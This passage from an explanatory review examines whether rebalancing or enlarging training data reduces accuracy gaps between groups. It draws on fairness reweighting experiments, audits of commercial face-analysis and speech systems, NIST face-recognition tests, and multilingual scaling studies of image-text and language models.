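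They attribute this to unlabelled details that still differed. If photographs of cooking often include children, for example, and children appear more often with women, a network may use children as a sign of cooking even when equal numbers of men and women cook. Balancing also shrank the COCO training set from 22,826 images to 6,156 and made the network much less accurate. The result concerns associations with gender and does not show whether the network recognised objects less accurately in photographs of women.

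Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, derived conditions under which balancing works. They gave each example the weight

P(y)P(z) / P(y, z),

where y is the label and z is the attribute. This removes the overall association between them. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.85% of the training photographs but would make up 6.3% if sex and hair colour were unrelated, so each would get a weight of 7.3.

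Rebalancing is guaranteed to work if, among examples with the same label, the features that truly indicate the label are unrelated to the attribute, and if no other part of the input helps predict the label in the balanced data.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with a coloured strip added to each image. At first, the colour was closely associated with whether the digit was high or low, and balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. They then made the colour depend on both the digit and the hidden attribute, so that one colour appeared with only one class of digit. After balancing, the colour still partly predicted the class, and worst-group accuracy was 0%. When they instead added a second misleading mark and left it unbalanced, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%.

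Balancing can also reduce accuracy unnecessarily if the features cause the label, as when a review's wording determines whether readers find the review helpful. In practice, developers seldom know enough about the causal relationships in their data to check these conditions in advance.

### Which groups to balance

Balancing the groups that show a disparity is the obvious choice, though it does not always remove the disparity. Alloula and colleagues tested this approach in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, after an earlier puzzling result. Weng and colleagues had found a gap between men and women in the detection of collapsed lungs, and changing the share of each sex did not remove it. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which were not equally common in men's and women's X-rays. The gap disappeared when the test images were balanced for these objects.

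To imitate this, the researchers built training sets with a misleading attribute. In the X-ray version, the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test images, pacemakers were unrelated to the diagnosis. The table compares results between the sexes, or the equivalent groups, averaged over four datasets and two methods (group DRO and resampling).

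| Groups used for rebalancing | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Pacemaker, diagnosis and sex | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Balancing by sex could not help, because the presence or absence of a pacemaker still matched the diagnosis in 87.5% of the training cases. The small deterioration in the table could be due to chance, but in 10 of 16 experiments, balancing by the attribute equivalent to sex reduced overall performance. Balancing by randomly chosen groups generally reduced it too.

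Splitting the right groups into smaller ones made little difference, and resampling and group DRO still beat ordinary training when some group labels were wrong. The developer therefore needs to suspect that a misleading attribute exists, but doesn't need perfect records of it. The experiments covered only misleading attributes, so rebalancing might affect a group that is scarce for other reasons differently.

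### Copying successful job applicants

In hiring, developers have tried duplicating only the records of successful minority applicants in the training data. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023) uses data on 2,501 applicants to a US service company. The company had passed 60% of white applicants and 43% of other applicants to the next stage. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.72. This ratio is a standard measure of adverse impact, and 1 means equal rates.

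The researchers trained 9,702 models to predict these decisions from interviews and questionnaires. They copied the records of successful Black and Hispanic applicants, or generated similar ones with SMOTE, until all groups had equal pass rates in the training data. For the most accurate model, rebalancing raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.72 and lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 69.3%. Copied and synthetic records had similar effects.

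The effect may be small partly because the models did not use ethnicity as an input, so adding copies of a successful Black applicant raises the scores of everyone who gave similar answers, including white applicants. The loss of accuracy is also hard to judge, because the study measured accuracy as agreement with the company's past decisions and had no data on how well anyone did the job.

### Synthetic images and patient records

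Modern generators can produce far more varied examples than SMOTE. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. They trained the generator on medical images, used it to produce equal numbers of images from each group while keeping diseases as common as before, and trained a classifier on a mixture of real and synthetic images.

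Accuracy at detecting cancer rose by 7.7 percentage points on tissue samples from a hospital not in the training data. Performance improved by 5.2% on chest X-rays from an outside source, and the gap between groups shrank by 44.6%. The gap became 7.5 times smaller for skin conditions.

However, the tissue generator had learned from 1.8 million unlabelled images as well as the 455,954 labelled ones, so the classifier gained information that reweighting the labelled images could not have supplied. The method helped most when two of the three training hospitals had few labelled images. This makes it promising for a hospital with many scans and few diagnoses, but there is little evidence here about whether it would help a group with few scans of any kind.

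*Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* describes HealthGen, a generator that creates intensive care records for chosen kinds of patient and reduced unfairness in some settings. Like a shared model, a generator can apply patterns learned from the majority to the minority, which helps if the patterns hold for both groups. If they do not, the synthetic minority records may repeat the majority's patterns under a minority label.

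A demanding test would give the generator only the 100 labelled minority records that the classifier already has and compare the result with simple reweighting. It would also evaluate the classifier only on real patients, because a synthetic test set could contain the generator's mistakes.

### Newer methods

Alloula and colleagues (2025) cite several comparisons in which methods for reducing disparity often failed to beat ordinary training. Much recent work leaves the data unchanged and alters how the network learns. *MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for diagnoses that combine several kinds of data, such as eye scans and clinical notes. The method tracks performance for each group during training and adjusts the network's updates accordingly.

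Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, divide a network's internal features into two sets, one for prediction and one for information about group membership. They note that many existing methods work only with two groups or two possible outcomes, and that few have mathematical guarantees.

Their own guarantee limits the difference between the groups' average outputs, but the limit includes a constant that can be as large as √2/p, where p is the smallest group's share of the population. This maximum is 2.8 for two equal groups and 141 if the smallest group makes up 1%, so the guarantee can be weakest for the groups most likely to lack data. Groups with similar average outputs can also differ in accuracy.

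A method that reduces disparity at one hospital may not do so at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that removing demographic shortcuts narrowed gaps between groups on data similar to the training data, but not on data from elsewhere. Some other clinically important measures got worse.

### How to detect levelling down

Levelling down can harm both groups, because a gap in accuracy also narrows if both lose accuracy and the better-served group loses more. In the hiring study, models that used only questionnaires had an average accuracy of 58.4% for white applicants and 55.8% for Black applicants. When the researchers copied successful minority applicants in the training data until minority pass rates were 1.4 times the white rate, accuracy fell to 54.5% and 54.1%, which narrowed the gap from 2.6 points to 0.4. The ratio of pass rates improved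 from 0.74 to 0.85 for non-white applicants as a whole, so whether the change was worthwhile depends on which measure matters.

Schrouff and colleagues found a more extreme case on CelebA when they penalised a network for treating men and women with the same hair colour differently. The gap in error rates fell from 24.3 percentage points to 0.1, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 79.1% to 81.3%. But worst-group accuracy fell from 31.4% to 14.6%. Results varied widely between runs, so the size of that fall is uncertain. Because the gap was so small, the network must have been about equally bad at recognising the worst group's hair colour in the other sex. Training on balanced data left a gap of 12.5 points but raised worst-group accuracy to 67.4%. A developer who compared only the gaps would have chosen the penalised network, even though its worst-group accuracy was the lowest of the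 three.

To detect levelling down, a developer needs each group's true positive and false positive rates before and after rebalancing, measured on the same real test records and reported with standard errors. The comparison should include an ordinary model whose settings were chosen for worst-group accuracy, since Idrissi and colleagues' results suggest this choice alone can explain much of the apparent benefit.

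## Audits of products before and after companies added data

In an audit of a commercial product, outsiders submit inputs and count the mistakes. Unlike a hospital that trains its own model, they usually cannot inspect or change the training data, because the company does not share the data, the model or the decision threshold. After audits of face analysis software found large disparities, several companies attributed the disparities to their data, collected more and released new versions, which the auditors then tested again.

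### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three online services that classify a face as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii offered these services to software developers, and Megvii's was called Face++.

Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one existing test set (IJB-A) and 7.4% in another (Adience), so these sets could have hidden a disparity. The researchers therefore built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations were near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker halves. About 271 people were darker-skinned women.

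The table shows error rates in the spring of 2017.

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The paper defines these rates as the share of a service's "female" or "male" answers that were wrong. But its numbers are consistent only if the rates are the share of people in each group whom the service misclassified. For example, averaging Microsoft's four group rates, weighted by group size, gives 6.3%, which is Microsoft's overall error rate.

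Chance cannot explain gaps this large. With 271 darker women, the standard error of IBM's 34.7% is about 2.9 percentage points. Photo quality is a more serious alternative, because the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. The researchers therefore analyzed South Africa separately, since its 437 portraits were sharp and consistent and included people of both skin types. Error rates for darker women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, close to those in the full set. All three services correctly classified every lighter woman in the South African portraits, but with only about 27 such women, the true error rate could have been as high as 10%.

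None of the companies said what data they had trained on, so the audit could not test whether having too few darker-skinned women in that data caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might not be the whole cause, because darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were less common in the training data.

A shortage of dark faces in the training data does not seem to explain the Face++ results by itself. The service made fewer errors on darker men than on lighter women, and almost all its errors on darker people were women classified as men (about 93, compared with about two men classified as women). A badly placed threshold can produce errors like these. The model calculates a score for each face, and the company chooses the score above which the answer is "male". Raising that threshold would have corrected some of the errors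 on women without any new training data, but it would also have caused new errors on men. The services did not let customers adjust the threshold, so the auditors could not measure how much difference it made.

### The retest

The researchers sent their results to the companies on 19 December 2017. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face recognition company, for the first time. In the table, the gap is the highest error rate among the four groups minus the lowest.

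| Service | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The gaps narrowed without levelling down. The error rate for lighter men stayed the same or fell by up to 0.3 points, and each company's overall error rate fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

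The retest also showed that Microsoft's new version misclassified only 1.5% of the same darker women, so their portraits must have contained enough detail for software to classify them reliably. This rules out one explanation of the original gap, which is that the women's error floor was high because cameras are often set up to expose lighter skin well and captured too little detail in darker faces. According to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*, Buolamwini similarly argued that the improvements refuted the idea that physics was the core of the problem.

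This inference would not hold if a company had trained its new model on the same portraits, since a model can memorise faces it has seen. The auditors had not given the companies their test set, but the paper explained how to rebuild it from public websites. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that the new versions might be tuned to this benchmark and perform worse on other faces. They also left out any face that a service failed to detect, so their error rates would not reveal a failure to detect darker faces.

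Comparing Amazon and Kairos with the companies named in Gender Shades cannot show how much of the named companies' progress was due to the audit. Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named, had much larger gaps in 2018 than Microsoft or Megvii. But nobody had tested them on these portraits in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Biometric Update reports that Kairos released a new algorithm, inspired by the research, in October 2018, after this retest.

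### What the companies changed

In *IBM to release world's largest facial analytics dataset*, IBM's Mojsilovic and Smith (2018) called the lack of diverse training data one of the biggest causes of bias in facial analysis. They said that IBM's improved service had cut its error rate nearly tenfold. However, the company had changed the model as well as the data. In a statement quoted in Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman, the best facial recognition software frequently thinks*, IBM said that the new service used "different training data and different recognition capabilities".

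The tenfold figure also depends on which answers are counted. IBM tested the new service on its own imitation of the parliamentary test set, counted only the answers in which the software was at least 99% confident, and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker women, a tenth of the original 34.7%. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found 17.0%, about half the original. Suppose a service classifies 100 women and gets 17 wrong, with 15 of those mistakes among 40 low-confidence answers. Dropping the 40 leaves two mistakes in 60, an error rate of 3.3%, although the model is the same.

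Mojsilovic and Smith also announced a public training set of more than a million face images, balanced across countries, and a separate test set of 36,000 with equal numbers from each ethnicity, gender and age group. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of annotations for a million photographs, as Raicu recounts in *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*. The photographs came from Flickr users who had not agreed to this use. IBM released the set almost a year after the improved service, so it is not evidence of what data that service was trained on.

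Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and test data, begun collecting more data with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It reported that error rates for people with darker skin had fallen by a factor of up to 20. In the retest, the error rate for women with darker skin fell by a factor of about 14. Microsoft said that AI is only as good as its training data, but it did not publish how well the old classifier performed on the new data, or the new classifier on the old data.

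The new data may well have been the main reason for these improvements. But a better model could also have raised accuracy most for darker women because the old one made the most errors on them, and a new threshold could have moved errors from women to men. In the controlled experiments, face recognition models were often less accurate for women even after training on equal numbers of women and men, so extra data may not equalise results.

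### False matches and missed matches

Classifying a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is, and it uses different methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition for the government. In its report *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that people had widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence about recognition. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police files, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

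A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the system's similarity threshold, and a missed match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. When someone tries to unlock a phone with their face, a missed match inconveniences the owner, while a false match lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false match can lead to an innocent person's arrest.

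Rates of false matches often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had more false matches than men, though this difference was smaller than the one between regions. Children and elderly people also had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

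A modest difference in similarity scores can produce a large ratio between two groups' false match rates. Suppose the scores of pairs of strangers in one group follow a bell curve, and the threshold, about four standard deviations above the average, lets through 3 pairs in 100,000. If another group's curve lies one standard deviation higher, the same threshold lets through about 129 pairs in 100,000, or 43 times as many. The second group's missed matches need not change, because they depend on the scores of photographs of the same person. Grother and colleagues could measure this effect because they used one threshold for everyone, as nearly all working systems do.

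The rate of missed matches depended heavily on how the photographs were taken. In US police photographs, which follow a standard designed to produce good images of people of all races, Black and white people had the lowest rates of missed matches, while Asian people and American Indians had higher rates. In the poorer photographs taken at border crossings, missed matches were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The same algorithms can therefore produce a disparity in one setting and not in another, and better lighting might remove it without retraining.

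### Where developers built the algorithms

A number of algorithms developed in China reversed the result for East Asian people, producing few false matches for them. This is some of the best audit evidence that training data matters, because if East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart, algorithms from every country should have produced more false matches for them.

The evidence is indirect because NIST tested finished algorithms and did not control what their developers had trained them on. Chinese developers probably had more photographs of East Asian people, but they may also have had better ones, or have checked their products more carefully on East Asian customers. They had a strong reason to fix any false matches they noticed in their main market, whether or not that meant adding data. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Face++ partly to see whether a Chinese product would do better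 on Asian faces, but their test set had no faces from Asian countries.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* web page now gives under-representation in the training data as one possible reason that false matches can differ between groups even when the photographs are good. It attributes missed matches largely to image quality, such as poor lighting for dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. If this is right, a developer who wants fewer false matches should look first at the training data, while an airport that misses many genuine matches should start by checking its cameras.

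NIST last updated the results on that page in March 2025. For each algorithm, it sets a threshold that gives 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then measures the false match rate among people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It divides the highest group's rate by the lowest. There are 50 groups, from five regions, five age groups and two sexes, so one very low rate can produce a huge ratio. NIST therefore also compares the highest rate with the average across groups. These measures make it easier to choose between algorithms, but they cannot show whether a better result came from more data.

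Overall accuracy has also continued to rise. In a presentation with results up to 2026, NIST used algorithms from one American developer, Rank One Computing, to illustrate "broad durable gains" since 2017 and warned of the risk of using old versions. NIST measured missed matches at a threshold that allows one false match in a million, so the results do not show whether false match rates became more equal between groups.

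### Searches of police databases

A police search compares one photograph with many, which can greatly increase a difference in false matches. Suppose police search for a face among 1,000 unrelated people from the same group. If each comparison has a 3 in 100,000 chance of a false match, the chance of at least one in the whole search is about 3%. If each has a 129 in 100,000 chance, it is about 73%. This calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, and some search algorithms work differently.

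NIST's 2019 study found that differences seen in one-to-one comparisons usually appeared in searches too. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that false matches were more common for African American women in searches of an FBI database of 1.6 million police photographs. But some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches between groups, so developers did not have to accept lower accuracy to reduce the disparity.

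The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that UK police were using to search the Police National Database, and the results were published in December 2025. At a low threshold setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a large difference that the combined figure conceals. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

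Replacing one supplier's algorithm with another's changes the training data, the model and the scale of the scores at once. It may be the quickest remedy for a police force, but it provides no more evidence about the cause than the updates by Microsoft and IBM did.

Grother and colleagues point out that a police investigator using face recognition may set no similarity threshold and ask for, say, the 50 most similar faces. Every search for someone who is not in the database then returns 50 wrong people, whatever the person's group. The disparity that matters is in how well the officers reviewing the list can reject them, which tests of the algorithm alone do not measure.

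### Speech recognition

In speech recognition, auditors can narrow down the cause of a disparity without seeing a company's training data. Many systems have traditionally combined an acoustic model, which identifies the sounds a person made, with a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. Either could disadvantage a group of speakers. The acoustic model might have been trained on too few examples of their pronunciation, and the language model on too few examples of their grammar and vocabulary.

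*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The 19.8 hours of speech were matched by the speakers' age and gender. The study measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, omitted or inserted, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "she is not at home" and the software writes "she is at home now", it has omitted one word and inserted one, so the rate is two in five, or 40%.

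The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a substantial gap. To find the cause, the researchers compared error rates on identical phrases that both Black and white speakers had used. The gap was just as large on these phrases. A language model should assign the same words the same probability whoever says them, so this result suggests that the acoustic models caused the gap, rather than unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary.

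The researchers recommended training on more varied speech, including African American Vernacular English. This is reasonable, though the test showed which part of the system failed without establishing why. The Black speakers came from communities in the eastern United States and the white speakers from California, and different projects had recorded them. Regional accents, microphones and background noise could account for part of the gap, even on identical phrases. A stricter test would record both groups in the same towns with the same equipment.

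The comparison of phrases is also harder to interpret for newer systems, in which a single network turns sound directly into text. A gap on identical phrases would still rule out differences in wording as the cause, but it could not be attributed to a separate acoustic model because these systems do not have one.

### Separating data from the other changes

Auditors can establish that a gap exists without knowing how a company built its product. They need enough people from each group, correct answers to compare with the product's, and the threshold that customers use. They can also rule out some causes by holding the inputs constant, as Koenecke and colleagues did with identical phrases. But measuring the effect of new training data requires retraining the model with only the data changed, which normally only the company can do.

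When a company updates both its data and its classifier, it can separate their effects with two extra training runs. The table uses invented error rates for darker-skinned women.

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 35% | 25% |
| New data | 20% | 4% |

An outside auditor would see only the fall from 35% to 4%. The other two figures show that the new data cuts the error by 15 points with the old classifier and by 21 with the new one. Data is therefore an important cause in this example, but its share of the 31-point improvement depends on which change is counted first. The company should set the threshold by the same rule in all four cases, or a change of threshold could look like an effect of the data.

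The new dataset may differ from the old one in the quality of its photographs and labels as well as in the number of darker-skinned women. To test whether the old dataset had too few of these women, the company could randomly remove some from the new dataset until it has only as many as before, then retrain the model. Any rise in their error rate would measure how much including more of them had helped.

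## Whether very large training sets close gaps between languages and countries

Developers of the largest models copy much of their data from the public web, so even a group with a tiny share of the data can have many examples. In a Google dataset of 100 billion captioned images, only 0.036% come from web pages in Telugu, a language of southern India, but that is 36 million images. A gap caused only by scarcity should therefore shrink as such a dataset grows, even if each group's share stays the same.

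Larger web datasets may not close gaps between languages and countries, because their mix of languages is very uneven. English pages supply 35% of Google's images and Maori pages about 0.001%. Developers also commonly filter what they collect, for example by discarding captions that are not in English, which can remove most of a group's examples.

### Better models and household objects

An image-text model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers. Training makes the list for each picture similar to the list for its caption. The model can then classify a new photograph without further training by choosing the label whose list is closest to the photograph's.

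Researchers usually score such models on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from a few Western countries. The test sets Dollar Street and GeoDE cover more of the world. Dollar Street has about 38,000 photographs of everyday items from households with very different incomes, and GeoDE has about 62,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object from six regions.

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on Dollar Street and GeoDE. Models with higher ImageNet scores also did better on Dollar Street, but accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European homes as for African ones. The gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates in all regions, and a model's ImageNet score did not predict the size of its regional gap.

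Gaps on Dollar Street should widen somewhat as models improve, because a model that recognises almost nothing has almost no gap. The 98 models also differed in design and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data. When Richards and colleagues sorted models by the amount of training data, those trained on more data had slightly wider gaps on average, but the results varied too much to establish a trend.

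A modest amount of relevant data had a much clearer effect. The researchers retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained model on Dollar Street photographs. On other Dollar Street photographs, average accuracy rose from 23% to 77% and the regional gap fell from 17.1 percentage points to 5.5. Part of this improvement may only reflect the model learning how Dollar Street labels its pictures. But the gap on GeoDE also fell, from 4.9 points to 1.6, although the retraining included no GeoDE photographs.

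### A hundred times as much of the same mixture

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test at Google. They compared models trained on the full dataset of 100 billion images with models trained on random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so those with the smallest dataset went through it 100 times. The data mixture and the amount of computing stayed the same, and only the number of distinct examples changed.

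Increasing the training set from 10 billion to 100 billion images made no significant difference to results on standard Western tests, but it significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity. For example, the middle-sized of three models identified where Dollar Street photographs were taken with 41.7% accuracy, up from 35.9%.

A model that recognises where a photograph was taken may still recognise what is in it better for some places than for others. The table shows how accurately the largest model named objects. The income bands are monthly household incomes of up to $200 and over $1,998.

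| | 1 billion images | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, poorest homes | 32.3% | 33.9% | 34.1% |
| Dollar Street, richest homes | 64.5% | 66.9% | 66.1% |
| Gap | 32.2 points | 33.0 points | 32.1 points |
| GeoDE, Africa | 91.5% | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| GeoDE, Europe | 95.2% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| Gap | 3.6 points | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger training sets reduce disparity. Their figures support this for regions, since Africa gained more than Europe, but not for incomes. Training on a hundred times as many images raised accuracy by less than two points for both the poorest and the richest homes, leaving a gap of 32 points between them.

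The smallest model's income gap narrowed from 32.5 points to 29.0, though about a point of that came from lower accuracy for the richest homes. The middle-sized model's gap widened slightly. Dollar Street has a limited number of test photographs, so changes of about a point may be noise.

The income gap may persist because web photographs rarely show poor homes. If nearly all the pictures captioned "stove" show gas or electric cookers, a model may still fail to recognise a clay stove after seeing ten times as many pictures. Some household objects may also be harder to identify from a photograph, in which case even a balanced dataset would leave a gap.

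### What filtering removes

Changing which images a model trains on can matter more than changing how many. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on image-text pairs from the whole web, on only the pairs with English captions, and on the worldwide pairs with their captions translated into English. They trained three models of each kind, each on 10 billion pairs.

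| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (household items) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The English-only model labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as Canada's CN Tower. On Dollar Street, its accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes was 32.5 points, compared with 27.4 for the model trained on translated worldwide data. This 5.1-point reduction is larger than any Wang and colleagues obtained from a hundredfold increase in data, although the two studies used different versions of the data and different training set-ups. Average accuracy rose with the worldwide data, but it fell for North America and Europe while rising for Africa and South America, so some of the narrowing may come from lower accuracy for better-off groups.

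Translation helped even though the images were the same, so different images cannot explain its benefit. It may have let captions in different languages reinforce one another, or it may have helped simply because the tests used English labels. Adding more foreign images alone produced only part of the gain.

A developer who chose between these models by their ImageNet scores would pick the one that did worst on landmarks and household items. Pouget and colleagues avoided this trade-off by training on worldwide data first and finishing with a short period on English data. The resulting models matched or beat the English-only ones on the Western tests and did better on the diverse ones. Models that started with English data stayed behind on the diverse tests even after further training on worldwide data.

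Quality filters can have a similar effect. Developers often use an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption matches its image, then discard the poor matches. Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion English pairs selected this way with 5 billion chosen at random. The filtered data produced better results on Western tests but worse results on tests of cultural diversity. A filter trained on their own multilingual data had the same drawback. The reason may be that the filter gives low scores to correct captions of things that were rare in its training data, such as a regional dance or festival. If so, collecting more data would not help much, because the filter would discard the new examples too.

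### Languages with a small share

The same Google models also had to match photographs with captions in 36 languages. The table shows how often the largest model chose a correct caption for a photograph.

| Language | Share of data | Images in the full dataset | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.4% | 35 billion | 46.8% | 48.6% | 50.4% |
| Hindi | 0.267% | 267 million | 23.1% | 37.7% | 39.4% |
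| Hebrew | 0.240% | 240 million | 48.0% | 66.1% | 69.2% |
| Bengali | 0.113% | 113 million | 11.8% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Swahili | 0.046% | 46 million | 11.1% | 23.1% | 25.9% |
| Maori | 0.001% | 1 million | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

Hebrew did better than English with less than a hundredth of the data. People wrote the captions separately in each language, so some languages' captions may be easier to match, and changes within one language are more reliable than comparisons between languages. Most languages with little data gained much more than English from the first tenfold increase, as a learning curve would predict. The second increase added less. Hindi's gap with English fell from 24 points to 11 after the first increase and did not shrink after the second.

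Maori was the exception and gained nothing. Every model trained on 100 billion examples, of which about a million were in Maori. That was too few, whether they were 10,000 different captions repeated 100 times or a million different captions used once. When the length of training is fixed, a language's share of the training examples limits how much the model can learn about it, however many different captions are available.

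Wang and colleagues raised the share of seven languages with little training data, including Maori, to 1% each by repeating their existing examples. Results improved significantly for these languages and fell slightly for widely used ones, and the average across all languages rose. Repetition can help when a model has not yet learned what the existing examples contain.

### When one language helps another

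Language models trained on text face a similar problem. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments, using models with up to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages. They measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Training on one language can reduce the loss in another if the two share words, grammar or script, an effect called transfer. But all the languages share the model's limited number of parameters, so adding languages can leave less capacity for each.

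To represent transfer, the researchers calculated how much text a language effectively has:

D_eff = S(D_t) + τ₁S(D₁) + τ₂S(D₂) + …

D_t is the amount of training text in the language itself, and D₁, D₂ and so on are the amounts in other languages. Each weight τ measures how useful another language's text is relative to text in the language itself. If τ were 0.1 for Spanish text in a model of Catalan, 20 billion words of Spanish would be as useful as 2 billion words of Catalan. The function S reduces the value of text that is used repeatedly in training. Like Rolf and colleagues' formula for groups, this one separates a group's own data from everyone else's, but it also allows some outside data to be more useful than the rest.

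The formula explained 82% of the variation in loss on language mixtures that the researchers had not used to fit it, compared with 64% for a version that counted only a language's own text.

They then measured transfer between pairs of languages. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of one language, trained another on equal amounts of that language and a partner language, and counted how many tokens the second model needed to reach the same loss. The partner helped if the second model needed fewer than 84 billion tokens, and neither helped nor hurt if it needed exactly 84 billion, since half of those would match the first model's 42 billion.

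Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, and English was among the five most useful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But the average score was negative even for pairs that shared a script (−0.23), and lower for pairs that did not (−0.39), so most partners did more harm than good at this model size. Urdu and Pashto did worse with every partner tested. Except among closely related languages, whether one language helped another was a poor guide to whether the reverse was true. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the others from other training results.

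The importance of script fits Alloula and colleagues' finding, from images and comments, that data carries over best between groups that a model represents similarly. It also makes a shortage of text a bigger problem for some languages than for others. A developer might partly make up for a shortage of Catalan text by adding Spanish, but adding English may do little for Urdu.

### Competition for capacity

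Researchers call the harm from adding languages to a model of fixed size the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues described it with the formula

loss = L∞ + A·K^0.11/N^α + B·K^(−0.04)/D_t^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The first fraction is the error from having too few parameters and the second is the error from having too little text. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the first by about 16%, because more languages share the same parameters, and cuts the second by about 5%, because each language learns a little from the others.

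A larger model can serve more languages without a higher loss in any of them. To serve four times as many, a developer needs about 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. These figures assume equal amounts of text in every language, which web data does not provide, so they describe what is possible and not what usually happens.

Additional text was about equally useful in all six languages that the researchers compared, including English and Swahili. But in the web dataset they used, Hindi and Swahili each had less than 0.3% as much text as English, so long training runs in those two languages had to repeat text, and their learning curves flattened.

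The study's formula for repetition shows why. If a language has U tokens of text and the model trains on D tokens of it, with D greater than U, the effective amount is

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ].

With λ = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, training on 1 billion tokens four times is worth about 2.6 billion new tokens, and ten times is worth about 3 billion, which is the limit however often the tokens are repeated. For these languages, data is still too scarce, even in a dataset drawn from the entire web.

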